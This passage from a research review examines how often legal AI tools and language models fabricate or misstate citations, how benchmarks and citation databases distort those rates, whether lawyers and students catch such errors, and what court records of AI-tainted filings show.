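Fourteen questions involved the law of more than one jurisdiction, and scores on these averaged 14 points lower. Only ChatGPT did equally well on both kinds of question. Fourteen questions are too few to measure the drop precisely. One of them required a survey of all 50 states. Counsel Stack timed out on it, and Alexi gave an incomplete summary from a secondary source. ChatGPT and the lawyers answered correctly but cited few authoritative sources. The test did not use any tool's dedicated 50-state workflow, which might have done better.

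### Why an 80% score is not a 20% hallucination rate

A review written for law librarians, LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research*, takes the accuracy scores of 78% to 81% to mean that "roughly one in five responses contains errors". The scoring system does not support that reading. Graders gave each answer between 0 and 3 points for accuracy:

- 3 points for a correct answer with no errors and at most minor omissions
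- 2 points for a correct conclusion with minor errors or omissions
- 1 point for a correct conclusion with flaws serious enough to make the whole answer unreliable
- 0 points for a wrong answer or none

An average of 80% is 2.4 points out of 3, which very different sets of answers could produce. If 80 of 100 answers earn 3 points and 20 earn none, a fifth of the answers are wrong or missing. If 40 earn 3 points and 60 earn 2, every answer reaches the right conclusion, but as many as 60 contain an error.

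The accuracy score also leaves out the citations. An answer that stated the law correctly but cited an irrelevant case could earn full marks for accuracy and nothing for authoritativeness, whereas Magesh and colleagues would have counted it as a hallucination. The authoritativeness score does not isolate such errors either, because an answer could get 1 point either for citing a source that did not support it or for leaving a statement without a citation. Readers therefore cannot calculate a hallucination rate from the published averages, or conclude that a tool scoring 80% here is better than Lexis+ AI, which answered 65% of the Stanford questions accurately.

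Human graders gave ChatGPT half a point on average for a question about federal campaign contribution limits that it did not attempt to answer. ChatGPT had instead suggested looking at the Federal Election Commission's website. Vals AI says the graders gave the credit "for unknown reasons".

### The vendors that did not appear

Neither LexisNexis nor Thomson Reuters appears in the results of Vals AI's legal research study. Vals AI tests a product only with the vendor's approval and lets the vendor withdraw before publication. Artificial Lawyer reports that at least one major vendor took part in the study and then chose not to make its results public. LexisNexis had opted out of an earlier Vals report, in February 2025, on tasks such as summarizing documents, according to Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI’s benchmarking report for legal research is out*.

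The published averages probably overstate the field's performance, because a vendor with a poor score has more reason to withdraw than one with a good score. Withdrawal does not prove that the missing product did badly, however. Artificial Lawyer suggests that a market leader has more to lose than a start-up from falling even 1% short of a competitor, and some companies had complained that the results of earlier studies were out of date by the time they appeared. A firm that subscribes to Lexis or Westlaw cannot look up its own tool in the results. Vals AI also discloses that at least one participant is its customer. Blind grading reduces this conflict of interest but does not remove it.

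Tara Waters, a consultant who works with Vals AI, told Artificial Lawyer that the study also had no questions asking for research to use in court filings, "which is really where we've seen the big issues" with public chatbots.

### False citations in ChatGPT's drafts

To test drafting directly, Liu and colleagues collected court filings that contained AI-generated false citations and wrote 92 prompts that could have produced them. One prompt was a request for an objection, supported by relevant cases, to a magistrate judge's recommendation that a plaintiff should have to pay court fees. It included a description of her finances. The researchers gave the same prompts to eight models that had each been the default for free ChatGPT users at some point between late 2023 and late 2025. They then looked up more than 8,000 case citations in Westlaw and in CourtListener, a free archive of court opinions.

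About 25% of the citations from GPT-3.5 were false, compared with 1.23% for the best release of GPT-4o, in mid-2024. The rate then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1, a statistically significant increase (p = 0.001). This contradicts the expectation that each new model would produce fewer false citations than the last.

Newer models also cite more cases per document, and less famous ones. The median case cited by GPT-3.5 had been cited more than 500 times, compared with as few as 105 times for GPT-4o. A lawyer may spot an error about a landmark case from memory, but she will have to look up an obscure one. Obscurity alone does not explain why the error rate rose again, though, because GPT-4o cited the least famous cases and had the lowest error rate.

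Small error rates per citation add up over a whole document. The experiment produced about 11 citations per draft (8,000 ÷ (92 × 8)). If errors were independent, such a draft would have a 13% chance of containing at least one false citation at GPT-4o's best rate (1 − 0.9877¹¹) and a 53% chance at GPT-5.1's (1 − 0.9343¹¹). False citations probably cluster in particular drafts, which would lower both figures.

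The prompts came from faulty filings, so they may be more likely than ordinary requests to elicit false citations. But the rates are a lower bound, because they cover only non-existent and misnamed cases. The series ends with GPT-5.1 in late 2025, so it doesn't show whether the rate has changed since.

### Newer models and statutes

*NitiBench+* (2026) tested 33 models on Thai law, including some of the leading models of 2026. In one part, the models had to cite statutes from memory. Claude Fable 5.1 invented none of the 6,157 sections it cited, Gemini 4 Argon invented one of 3,692, and GPT-6.1 Terra invented 0.2%. All 13 proprietary models and two open-weight models from DeepSeek had rates at or near zero, but several smaller open models invented between 11% and 24% of the sections they cited. Specialist training helped only a little in the one direct comparison, where a legal version of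 GLM 5.3 Flash invented 11.1% and the ordinary version invented 14.9%.

If errors are independent, finding none in 6,157 citations means the true rate is very likely below 0.05% (roughly 3 divided by 6,157). This rate covers only citations to non-existent sections, and *NitiBench+* excludes citations that could not be confirmed or ruled out using its collection of laws.

The test covers statutes, and models seem to make more errors with cases. *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam* (Choi, Sakaguchi and Yamada, 2026) allows a direct comparison within the same answers. A law graduate checked every law and precedent mentioned in 189 essays by three older models: OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4o, and Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus. The graduate marked a mention as hallucinated if the name or number was wrong, or if a quotation contradicted its source. By that standard,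 381 of 2,575 mentions of laws (14.8%) and 295 of 441 mentions of precedents (66.9%) were hallucinated. Models may reproduce statutes more accurately than individual decisions because statutes form a fixed, numbered list that many documents repeat.

The Japanese results also show why a low hallucination rate can mislead. GPT-4o hallucinated 10% to 12% of its mentions of authorities, depending on the prompt, compared with 23% to 35% for o3. But when the models got only the exam question, GPT-4o mentioned about five authorities per essay and o3 about 32. The law professors who marked the essays rated all of GPT-4o's as poor and gave o3 higher average scores, though a reader would have had to find about 11 false references per o3 essay. Each model had its lowest hallucination rate when the researchers added the text of the relevant statutes to the prompt.

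*LegalCiteBench* (Chen, Yin and Zhou, 2026) tested 21 models on supplying American case authorities without a search tool. On the tasks that depended most on recalling cases, 20 of the models had a "misleading answer rate" above 94%, and neither larger size nor legal training helped much. This looks far worse than the 6.57% that Liu and colleagues found for GPT-5.1, but the two results are compatible. A model drafting a brief can choose cases it remembers well, while *LegalCiteBench* asks for particular authorities and counts concrete answers that are wrong or overlap little with the expected ones. A high rate therefore shows that a model is a poor substitute for a case database, but it does not mean that the model invents 94% of the cases in an ordinary draft.

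*Do LLMs Fabricate Legal Citations?* (2026), a smaller test, asked models questions in Arabic and English about Saudi data protection law and its European counterpart, the GDPR. The models could answer that no such article existed or that they were unsure, but GPT-OSS-120B still had a fabrication rate of 24%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash had 20% on a partial run of 55 questions. These rates cannot be compared with the near-zero rates for Thai law because they include citations of real but incorrect articles as well as invented ones.

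Hallucination rates may also vary by location. *Place Matters*, a 2025 study by Curran and colleagues, as summarized by LLRX, tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on the same legal scenarios for different cities. The hallucination rate was 45% for Los Angeles, 55% for London and 61% for Sydney. All three models date from 2024, so the differences between cities are now more informative than the rates themselves.

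No comparable count was found for the leading 2026 models on American case law. The Thai results make it plausible that outright invention is now rare in the best models, at least for statutes, but they cannot establish this for American cases.

### When a gap in the database looks like a hallucination

Checking thousands of citations by hand is expensive, so researchers often look them up automatically. This works only if the reference database is nearly complete, as *Citation Grounding Measures the Oracle* (Ovcharov, 2026) shows with Ukrainian law. The study put 100 questions to four commercial models and extracted the statute articles they cited. It counted an article as a hallucination if it was missing from a database of citations from Ukrainian court decisions.

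The first version of the database held about 467,000 citation records, and 15% to 21% of the models' citations appeared to be false. Ten weeks later, a fuller version drawn from the same national registry held 331 million records. When the same answers were checked against it, 0.1% to 1.1% of the citations appeared to be false. The ranking of the four models also changed, but with 100 questions, no difference between them was statistically reliable under either version.

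One answer about customs violations cited articles 461 to 466 of the Customs Code, which govern liability for such violations. All six were missing from the smaller database, so the answer scored zero. Ovcharov also looked up 54 citations that the smaller database had flagged in answers from a fifth system, a research tool with its own search, and found that all 54 were real articles.

The larger database flagged only four distinct citations from the four models. Two were clearly invented, including article 393 of a Housing Code that ends at article 193. One was a real article that no court decision in the database had cited. Ovcharov could not classify the fourth, which may have been repealed. A lookup of this kind cannot distinguish an invented article from a repealed or unindexed one.

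Ovcharov, the sole author, works for a legal AI company, which would ordinarily call for caution about the finding that models rarely invent citations. However, he is correcting his own earlier paper, and the correction removes the apparent lead of the fifth system, LEX Chat. He has released the answers and the list of articles in the larger database, but nobody can repeat the original test because routine maintenance overwrote the smaller database.

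His first result, 15% to 21%, was almost entirely an artifact. Its closeness to the Stanford range of 17% to 33% is not independent confirmation, because the two figures measured different things. The Stanford figure avoids this problem because people read the answers and sources. Liu and colleagues reduced the risk by using Westlaw as well as CourtListener. In a separate exercise, they found that CourtListener lacked 2,854 of 27,949 distinct citations from federal appeals briefs filed before 2022, so a count using it alone could have marked about one in ten real citations as false.

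### Systems that search before answering

Commercial research tools retrieve documents before they write, so tests of a model's memory are a poor guide to how they perform. In *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?*, Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026) tested eight retrieval systems built for research. Each combined one of two search methods, matching words or matching meanings, with one of four language models: GPT-4, GPT-5 and two older open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mixtral 8x7B. The systems answered 149 questions on the GDPR in English and 168 on Luxembourg's civil code in French.

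The researchers divided the answers into individual claims and counted a claim as hallucinated if the evidence contradicted it or didn't support it. GPT-5 with word search did best by this measure. On the GDPR, 1.5% of its claims were hallucinated, but 20.1% of its answers contained at least one such claim. On the civil code, the figures were 1.2% and 8.3%. The GDPR answers averaged 18 claims each, which is why the rate per answer was so much higher than the rate per claim.

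Llama 3.1 8B did worst, with at least one hallucinated claim in up to 48.3% of its GDPR answers and 45.8% of its civil code answers. Most of the faulty answers across the eight systems contained just one unsupported claim. Such answers are less wrong overall but harder to catch by sampling. If an 18-claim answer has one error, a reader who checks one claim at random has a 1 in 18 chance of finding it.

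Das and colleagues repeated the test with six of the systems on 142 new questions that a legal expert had written. They conclude that the main trends held, which is only partly true. The Llama systems still tended to do badly, but GPT-5 with word search, the best system in the first test, went from hallucinating in 8.3% of its civil code answers to 33.8%, level with one of the Llama systems. GPT-4 with search by meaning now did best, hallucinating in 4.2% of its answers on the GDPR and 8.5% on the civil code.

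Questions with a false premise were often difficult for the systems. One example from the original set asks how the GDPR requires companies to submit their assessments to a public registry, which it does not. On the expert's 26 GDPR questions of this type, the six systems hallucinated in 11.5% to 53.9% of their answers. The commercial tools in the Stanford audit mostly did better on false premises, but the questions and grading were different.

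The study has two weaknesses. Its labels for supported and unsupported claims came from an existing benchmark's evaluation process, and the researchers list expert review of such labels as future work. Some of its "strict" rates, which should count only contradicted claims, are also impossible as defined. For GPT-5 with word search on the civil code, the strict rate is 16.6% of answers, but only 8.3% of answers contain any hallucinated claim. The strict rates are best ignored until someone explains the discrepancy.

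### Which rates can be compared

The table gives the date of testing where the study reports it and otherwise the year of publication.

| Study | Date | System | What counts as an error | Denominator | Rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Magesh and colleagues | March–May 2024 | Lexis+ AI, two Thomson Reuters tools | False statement or unsupportive citation | Questions | 17–33% |
| Vals AI | July 2025 | Alexi, Counsel Stack, Midpage, ChatGPT | None: average of points for accuracy | Available points | 78–81% (a score, not an error rate) |
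| Liu and colleagues | Models from late 2023 to late 2025 | Eight ChatGPT default models | Non-existent or misnamed case | Case citations | About 25% (GPT-3.5), 1.23% (best GPT-4o), 6.57% (GPT-5.1) |
| Chen and colleagues | 2026 | 21 models without search | Wrong authority, or little overlap with the expected ones | Answers on recall-heavy tasks | Above 94% for 20 models |
| *NitiBench+* | 2026 | Leading proprietary models, from memory | Non-existent Thai statute section | Checkable citations | 0–0.2% for the models named above |
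| Choi and colleagues | 2026 (models from 2024–2025) | o3, GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus | False or misquoted Japanese law or precedent | Mentions | 5–35% |
| *Do LLMs Fabricate Legal Citations?* | 2026 | GPT-OSS-120B, Gemini 2.5 Flash | Wrong or non-existent article | Responses | 24%, 20% |
| Ovcharov | 2026 | Four commercial models | Ukrainian statute article missing from a database | Citations, averaged by answer | 15–21% or 0.1–1.1%, depending on the database |
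| Das and colleagues | 2026 | Eight research systems with search | Unsupported or contradicted claim | Answers | 8–48% |

The safest comparisons are within a row, such as GPT-4o with GPT-5.1 in the drafting experiment. Between rows, the closest match is *NitiBench+* with Ovcharov's larger database. Both measure non-existent statute articles as a share of citations, and in both the rate was about 1% or less for the commercial models tested. The Stanford audit and the study by Das and colleagues both score whole answers from systems that search before answering, but they differ in the law covered, the questions asked and the grading, so the overlap in their ranges only weakly supports either result.

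The 17% for Lexis+ AI and the 6.57% for GPT-5.1 should not be compared at all, because both the definition and the denominator differ.

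## Experiments on whether readers catch errors in fluent legal text

Thomson Reuters and the Stanford researchers disagree about how easily lawyers spot a real source cited for a point it doesn't support. An experiment could test this directly by giving lawyers AI answers with planted errors and counting how many they catch. Repeated searches found no published experiment of this kind with lawyers, judges or law students. The available studies address the question only indirectly, mostly by counting the errors left in work that students wrote with AI or by asking legal experts to rate text without telling them who wrote it.

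### What survived into students' work

*AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues, 2026) reports the most informative trial, run in the fall of 2024. The researchers gave second- and third-year law students at the universities of Minnesota and Michigan six assignments typical of a junior lawyer's work, such as writing a persuasive letter, analyzing a complaint (the document that opens a lawsuit) and drafting a non-disclosure agreement. For each assignment, a student used o1-preview, Vincent AI or no AI tool. OpenAI's o1-preview is a reasoning model, which works through a problem before answering, but it did not search a legal database. Vincent AI, a research tool from vLex, retrieves legal sources before a version of GPT-4o writes the answer.

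Students rotated through the conditions, doing two assignments with each tool and two without AI, according to the trial's public registration, Barry and colleagues' *The Impact of Specialized AI tools for Lawyering Tasks* (2024). Law professors graded the work from 1 to 7 on accuracy, analysis, organization, clarity and professionalism, and students reported their own times. The results below come from LawNext's *Another new study of legal AI* (2025) and vLex's press release *Ready for Primetime* (2025). The last row assumes that all 127 students finished all six assignments, or 254 submissions per condition.

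| | No AI | Vincent AI | o1-preview |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gain in quality (four of six assignments) | Baseline | 8–15% | About 10–28% |
| Time saved (five of six assignments) | Baseline | 14–37% | 12–28% |
| Hallucinations in submitted work | 4 | 3 | 11 |
| Hallucinations per 100 submissions | 1.6 | 1.2 | 4.3 |

Most of the gain in quality was in clarity, organization and professionalism, and the evidence on accuracy was mixed. On average, work written with o1-preview read better than work written without AI but contained more hallucinations.

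The counts are too small to support fine distinctions. If the hallucination rate were the same with o1-preview as with no AI, a split of 15 hallucinations at least as uneven as 11 to 4 would still occur by chance about 12% of the time. For the 11 to 3 split between o1-preview and Vincent AI, the figure is about 6%. Both figures assume that the hallucinations are independent, although one careless student could account for several. vLex's headline said that Vincent AI produced fewer hallucinations "than humans", based on three hallucinations with Vincent AI and four with no AI.

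The trial also can't show how good the students were at catching errors, because the researchers counted hallucinations only in the finished work. The 11 that remained with o1-preview might be nearly all the hallucinations the students saw, or a small fraction of them. Vincent AI's low count could mean that it made few mistakes or that its sources helped students catch its mistakes. The count also leaves out any hallucinations that both the students and the researchers missed.

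The 2025 abstract of *AI-Powered Lawyering* gives productivity gains of 38–115% for Vincent AI and 34–140% for o1-preview, while the 2026 abstract gives 50–130% overall. The hallucination counts above come from the 2025 version, so the final counts may differ slightly. Clio, which now sells Vincent, gives the number of students as 137 in *Is AI Accurate Enough for Legal Work?* The researchers registered the trial on December 20, 2024, more than six weeks after it ended, and did not list hallucinations among the outcomes. The two AI companies provided free access but no money.

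Students in an experiment know less law than practicing lawyers, and they may be less careful because they risk neither a client's case nor a court sanction. But they may have had more time per assignment than a lawyer with a full caseload. It is unclear which of these differences matters most, so the rates could be higher or lower in practice.

### Training people to check

A smaller Australian study looked at students who had practiced checking AI output. Armin Alimardani, who teaches law at the University of Wollongong, encouraged students in an elective course to use AI for a report on the legal and ethical issues of autonomous vehicles. He held practical sessions on verification and gave feedback. Of the 72 students, 28 let him study their assignments. He describes the results in *The siren's song of GenAI*, an article in LSJ, a magazine for lawyers in New South Wales.

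Completely invented sources were rare. More often, students cited real sources for claims those sources did not contain. One student wrote that autonomous vehicles could remove up to nine out of ten cars in urban areas. The source's claim was about shared "TaxiBots" combined with high-capacity public transport in a mid-sized European city. Another student wrote that Caterpillar's haul trucks had moved more than 5 billion tons of material in 2021–22, but the source gave only the amount, not the period.

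Alimardani overlooked several such errors when he first read the assignments. He found them only after spending several hours on each assignment, comparing every claim with its source, and he says he would probably have missed many of them without the study. This is a rare direct observation of an experienced legal reader missing AI errors that he later confirmed. But it covers only one marker, and he does not report how many errors he missed or found.

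In his explanation, which he calls "verification drift", users start out cautious but become more confident and check less as they read authoritative, well-written text. The assignments show that errors remained after training, which is also the main finding of his peer-reviewed article, *Borderline disaster*, but not that the students' caution faded over time. Some students may never have intended to check every claim, and others may have run out of time. The training may still have prevented some errors, since the course had no untrained comparison group.

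Encountering fabricated citations may make people check more carefully. In *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026), a survey of 380 Indian law students, those who had come across fabricated citations several times rated their own checking at 4.2 out of 5 on average, compared with 2.8 among those who never had. The paper attributes this difference to students verifying more after AI has misled them, but the reverse is also possible, since people who check more citations will find more false ones. Respondents may also overrate their own checking. Most (81.6%) knew that submitting hallucinated cases could lead to contempt-of-court consequences, although 71.1% had received no formal training in the ethical use of AI.

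Training can also reduce the need for checking by changing what people ask AI to do. Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026), in *Courts of Tomorrow*, randomly assigned 1,559 Pakistani trial judges to three groups. The first received JudgeGPT, an assistant that searches Pakistani law, and training on how to use it. The second received JudgeGPT and a general course on technology and law, and the third received only the general course. Training on the tool increased its use fourfold compared with the general course. It also moved judges toward tasks such as improving and summarizing text, and away from open-ended legal questions, whose answers take more work to verify.

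These were working judges deciding real cases, and districts with more exposure to the trained users resolved more cases without a rise in appeals. But appeal rates are a weak measure of hallucinations, because a losing party has to notice the error, think it matters and be able to pay for an appeal. The rates also cover whole districts, so they do not show whether any particular judge caught a mistake.

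### Readers who were looking for faults

Law students find many faults when they have plenty of time and know to look for them. In *Testing the Frontier*, Hyde-Vaamonde and Keller (2025) gave 12 students at King's College London four hours to criticize the text, arguments and sources of an AI-generated essay on financial law. The students noticed missing citations, non-scholarly sources, outdated examples, and conceptual mistakes such as confusing regulation with oversight and policymaking.

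The exercise gives no detection rate because nobody had established how many errors the essay contained. The students were also more likely to succeed than they would have been in legal work, because they worked in groups with teaching staff present and their only task was to find faults. A lawyer reading a research answer is usually trying to solve a client's problem and has no particular reason to expect errors in that particular answer.

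A proper test would need legal text with a known number of errors of each kind, readers with a realistic task and deadline, and some error-free text to show how often readers raise false alarms. Liu and colleagues have already created suitable material by putting known citation errors into a dataset of 1,300 excerpts from briefs, but they used it to test software rather than people.

An AI summary can also mislead readers by what it leaves out. In *Law or Flaw*, Shostak, Wintz and Petkovsek (2026) gave undergraduate criminal justice students either an excerpt from a court decision or an AI summary of it, and asked both groups the same questions. Students with the summary could not answer correctly or in full because it lacked the detail and nuance of the original. The study tested comprehension in people with no legal training, but it suggests a limit on reviewing any summary alone, since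 even careful readers cannot notice that a fact is missing if they have never seen it.

### Why a false citation looks right

One proposed reason lawyers miss errors is that citations have a fixed format. A false citation with two surnames, a volume number, a reporter and a page looks like a real one. No experiment has isolated this effect in legal readers, and the closest evidence comes from science. GPTZero, a company that sells AI-detection software, identified 100 hallucinated citations in 51 papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. At least three reviewers had evaluated each paper without catching the hallucinated citations.

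The reviewers were judging the research and may never have tried to look up the references. The count therefore suggests that a false citation in the right format raises little suspicion among experts reading for something else. It doesn't measure how many false citations a lawyer would miss when checking for them.

Lawyers may also miss errors because no lawyer knows all the cases. The shift toward less famous cases in newer ChatGPT models makes this explanation more plausible, but Liu and colleagues found that shift in a drafting experiment that included no readers. To test the explanation, researchers would have to give lawyers errors about familiar and unfamiliar cases and compare how many they caught of each.

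### Real sources, false claims

A link to a real case may make a false claim more believable, but it also makes the claim quicker to check, so its overall effect could go either way. In the trial by Schwarcz and colleagues, students using Vincent AI, which lets users check its output against legal sources, submitted few hallucinations. That fits the more hopeful view that links help readers catch errors, but the two AI tools in the trial also differed in many other ways. A clean test would show the same false statement to some readers with a link and to others without one, and no such test with legal readers was found.

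Lawyers may also confirm that a case exists without reading what the court held. In the Wollongong assignments, misreported sources were more common than invented ones, which fits this pattern, but the AI tools may have invented few sources to begin with. In *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?*, public defenders said that misleading summaries and inaccurate interpretations were harder to detect than obvious citation errors. These are impressions from interviews, and they cannot include errors the lawyers never noticed.

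A citation check may miss other problems in a brief. In Bloomberg Law's *AI Slop Filings Show Lawyers Must Do More Than Check Citations*, a practitioner describes an opposing brief that the practitioner's office attributed to AI. The cases were real and the citations were accurate, but the brief referred to an attorney's declaration that did not exist and used arguments from a privileged memo written for a client.

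Advocate's *How AI introduces errors into your documents*, a practitioner's article, argues that ordinary proofreading misses AI errors because they are structurally hard to detect with the skills lawyers have developed over their careers. This explanation is reasonable but is one lawyer's opinion. An experiment could test it by recording which sources lawyers open and how much of each they read.

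### Polished prose and blind preference

Well-organized writing may also make readers less careful. Studies in which legal experts compare answers without knowing who wrote them offer some support for this. In one study, *Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers*, contracts professors from 14 US law schools wrote and answered 40 questions of the kind first-year students ask. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and NotebookLM answered the same questions, according to ABA Journal's *Artificial intelligence is better tutor than law profs, new study finds*. The study involved 16 professors and 2,918 comparisons, according to Wally Boston's *The Uncomfortable Lesson of “Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers”*.

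The professors preferred the AI answer about 75% of the time. They also flagged AI answers as potentially misleading or harmful far less often than human ones, according to Stanford University's *AI outperforms law professors in blind study* (2026). The researchers matched the AI answers to the length and structure of the human ones, according to Stanford Law School's *AI Outperforms Law Professors in Stanford Law Study*, so length does not explain the preference.

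The result shows that AI prose does not generally strike law professors as suspicious. It does not show that the prose deceived them, since the AI answers may have been better. Sarath Sanga, a coauthor of the study, notes that legal questions often have no right answer, and a preference cannot measure errors unless someone has independently identified them. The answers were also relatively easy to judge. A contracts professor can assess a short answer to a first-year question from memory, whereas a lawyer may have to read several unfamiliar cases to assess a research memo.

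Other expert readers have been more critical. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) compared the official examiners' grades with GPT-4o's for AI answers to the qualifying exam for Poland's National Board of Appeal. The two gave broadly similar scores for style and language, but GPT-4o gave much higher scores for substance, especially the use of legal provisions and the flow of logic. The examiners evidently judged the legal content separately from the writing. The King's College students also praised the AI essay's "great-sounding English" and still criticized its content. But both groups had the task of evaluating the text, so neither study shows how readers behave when they want to use an answer.

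Graders in blind studies may still suspect that AI wrote some of the texts. In *Are LLMs Court-Ready?* (2025), legal experts graded anonymized exam scripts by people and AI models, and their comments often suggested that they suspected some scripts were AI-written. A suspicious grader may look harder for errors than a lawyer who trusts the tool, so the results could overstate how critically people read AI text in ordinary work.

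### Automation bias and judges

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output with less checking than it needs. Much of the evidence comes from outside law. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) discusses human oversight under the European Union's AI law. It cites a 2012 review by Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt, published in a medical informatics journal, on how often the bias occurs, what influences it and what reduces it. The paper also cites more recent studies on national security and hiring.

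Studies of judges who use risk scores show that legal decision-makers do not always defer to machines. These scores estimate, for example, how likely a defendant is to reoffend. *Building a Better Lawyer* (Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues, 2024) summarizes the research. In Virginia, judges were more lenient with young defendants and more severe with Black defendants than the scores recommended, and the overall incarceration rate did not fall as planned. Preliminary results from a randomized trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, showed that a risk score had little effect on judges' decisions. In Travis County, Texas, however, pretrial detention fell after scores were introduced, in line with the county's policy.

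However, how judges use risk scores is a poor guide to how lawyers use research answers. A judge has other information about the defendant and can easily ignore a single number. A lawyer usually asks a research tool about something she does not know, and the tool returns a complete argument that she could paste into a brief. The court studies show that automation bias isn't inevitable in law, but they cannot show how common it is in legal research.

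Biases that also occur without AI may affect whether lawyers catch errors. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI and judicial decisions, cites experiments that found confirmation bias, the tendency to favor evidence for what one already believes, in jurors and professional judges. It also cites evidence of anchoring, in which an initial figure or idea pulls later judgments toward it. An AI answer that a lawyer reads before the cases could act as an anchor, but this is still a hypothesis because the experiments concerned other kinds of information.

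A 2026 trial at the University of Minnesota came closer to ordinary use of AI. Midwest Frontier AI's *Does AI Erode Legal Reasoning?* reports that about 100 law students wrote a memo without AI, applying unfamiliar property law to a client's facts, and then had 20 minutes to revise it with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Many memos were modestly worse after revision, and the stronger students seemed most at risk. The students had just worked through the problem themselves, so they should have been well placed to reject bad changes.

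Automation bias could explain this, but so could the short deadline, and a memo could get a lower grade without containing hallucinations. More encouragingly, students who had earlier used AI to summarize the legal sources understood the law no worse than those who had not, and they applied it better when they later worked without AI. At least in this trial, using AI did not leave students less able to judge an argument. The article's writer commented on a draft of the study and sells training on AI risks to lawyers.

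### Helping readers check

Some researchers are trying to make AI summaries easier to verify by showing readers which parts of the source they came from. Nielsen and colleagues describe a 2021 test by Norkute and colleagues in which two legally trained employees reviewed one-sentence AI summaries of complaints. Darker highlighting marked the words in the complaint that had most influenced the model. This highlighting reduced the average review time by 44%, from 148 to 83 seconds. A simpler method, which highlighted words that also appeared in the summary, saved no time.

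The employees also said that the first kind of highlighting made them trust the summaries more. Greater speed and trust are improvements only if readers still catch the mistakes, and the reported results do not include how many the employees caught. A test with two participants could not have measured this precisely.

Nielsen and colleagues followed it with a larger experiment that asked 206 law students to find relevant text in a complaint and judge the complaint's quality. AI highlighting made them about 30% faster with no measurable loss of quality, while a one-sentence AI summary made no difference. Students who had both were faster than those with neither, but slower than those with highlighting alone. The experiment suggests that pointing readers to the original text helps more than giving them a summary, but it did not test whether they would notice a false summary. Two of the four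 researchers work for Thomson Reuters, which was already using the model commercially.

*Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions* (Farzi, Dietz and Lewis, 2026) describes a prototype meant to help people check AI summaries of depositions, the transcripts of sworn testimony that lawyers take before trial. Longer documents are harder to check, and the paper's nine sample transcripts average about 3,760 lines each. A language model extracts facts, called nuggets, from the transcript and records the page and line numbers that support each one. It then grades each nugget as fully present, partly present or missing in the summary. It also assesses whether each citation in the summary is accurate, covers the claim and is sufficient to support it.

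The prototype displays the summary next to the transcript and highlights doubtful passages. In one example, a summary gave the value of a life insurance policy as $10 million. The witness had confirmed the amount but had not said that it was for life insurance. The prototype marked the citation as insufficient, but also as accurate and as covering the claim. A lawyer can click a citation to jump to the cited testimony, then decide whether to change the summary. The prototype can also compare two summaries of the same deposition, using colors to mark the facts that appear in both or in only one.

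This could save a lawyer from searching thousands of lines for each statement. However, the checker is a language model (Claude 3 Haiku), and the summaries come from a related model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. If the checker fails to extract a fact from the transcript, it cannot flag that fact as missing from the summary. It may also approve an unsupported statement, and a lawyer who relies on the highlighting may skip that passage. Farzi and colleagues describe the prototype but report no test with users, so it is not yet known whether lawyers would find more errors with it.

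## What court records of false citations show and what they miss

Experiments haven't measured how often lawyers miss AI errors, but court decisions record many cases in which a false citation reached a judge. Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, has collected 2,334 such cases from around the world. They show who files false citations and which errors courts notice. They don't show what share of AI errors lawyers catch, because there is no public record of errors that lawyers correct before filing or errors that nobody notices.

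### How a case enters the database

Charlotin started the database in April 2025 because he could find little data on legal hallucinations, according to the ABA Journal profile *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). He finds cases through referrals, targeted searches and software that extracts and tags information. For each case he lists the court, date, type of party, AI tool, kinds of error and outcome.

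Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* covers decisions in which a court or tribunal discussed AI use in more than a passing reference and found or implied that a party had relied on hallucinated content. An opponent's allegation is usually not enough, but he includes some decisions in which the court did not confirm the alleged AI use, and he calls this a judgment call. He does not try to track every fake citation or every use of AI in court.

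For a case to enter Charlotin's database, a false citation must reach the court, someone must notice it, a judge must write about it and connect it with AI, and Charlotin must find the decision. When Riana Pfefferkorn analyzed the database in October 2025 for *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, she left out a case in which judges had questioned an attorney at oral argument about hallucinations in his brief, because there was no written opinion yet.

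Even a judge who suspects AI may not look for every error. In the Kansas case *Mendez v. City of Topeka*, the court did not establish whether the plaintiff's brief contained hallucinations. Charlotin ran the brief through PelAIkan, a citation checker he developed and markets, and it identified at least two hallucinations and several misrepresentations.

Not every entry involves a punishment. Vaquill, a company that sells access to US legal data, analyzed the database's downloadable file on October 12, 2026. It found that 116 of the 587 US entries involving lawyers recorded a professional sanction. Others ended with a warning, an order to explain the error or a payment.

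### Rapid growth, then a possible decline

The database listed 116 cases on May 25, 2025 (Willison, 2025), 912 by late January 2026, 1,455 by May 17 and 2,184 by October 10. The count was 2,334 in Robert's profile of November 23.

Some of this growth comes from Charlotin finding older decisions, but a separate Canadian count also rose steeply. Law360 Canada (2026) describes a keyword search of public decisions from January 2024 to March 10, 2026, which found 211 non-existent cases cited in 111 decisions. Seven were from 2024, 80 from 2025 and 24 from the first ten weeks of 2026. In 29 of the 111 decisions, the court did not conclusively establish where the false cases came from, so a database limited to AI hallucinations could leave some of them out.

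Liu and colleagues, who sorted citation errors into five kinds, have also identified more than 1,000 filings with false citations. In the blog post *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson explain that this total combines their own work with other tracking efforts, so it is not an independent check on Charlotin's count.

The number of new cases may now be falling. According to Robert, Charlotin counted 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the fourth up to late November. Charlotin attributes the decline largely to better AI models and tools.

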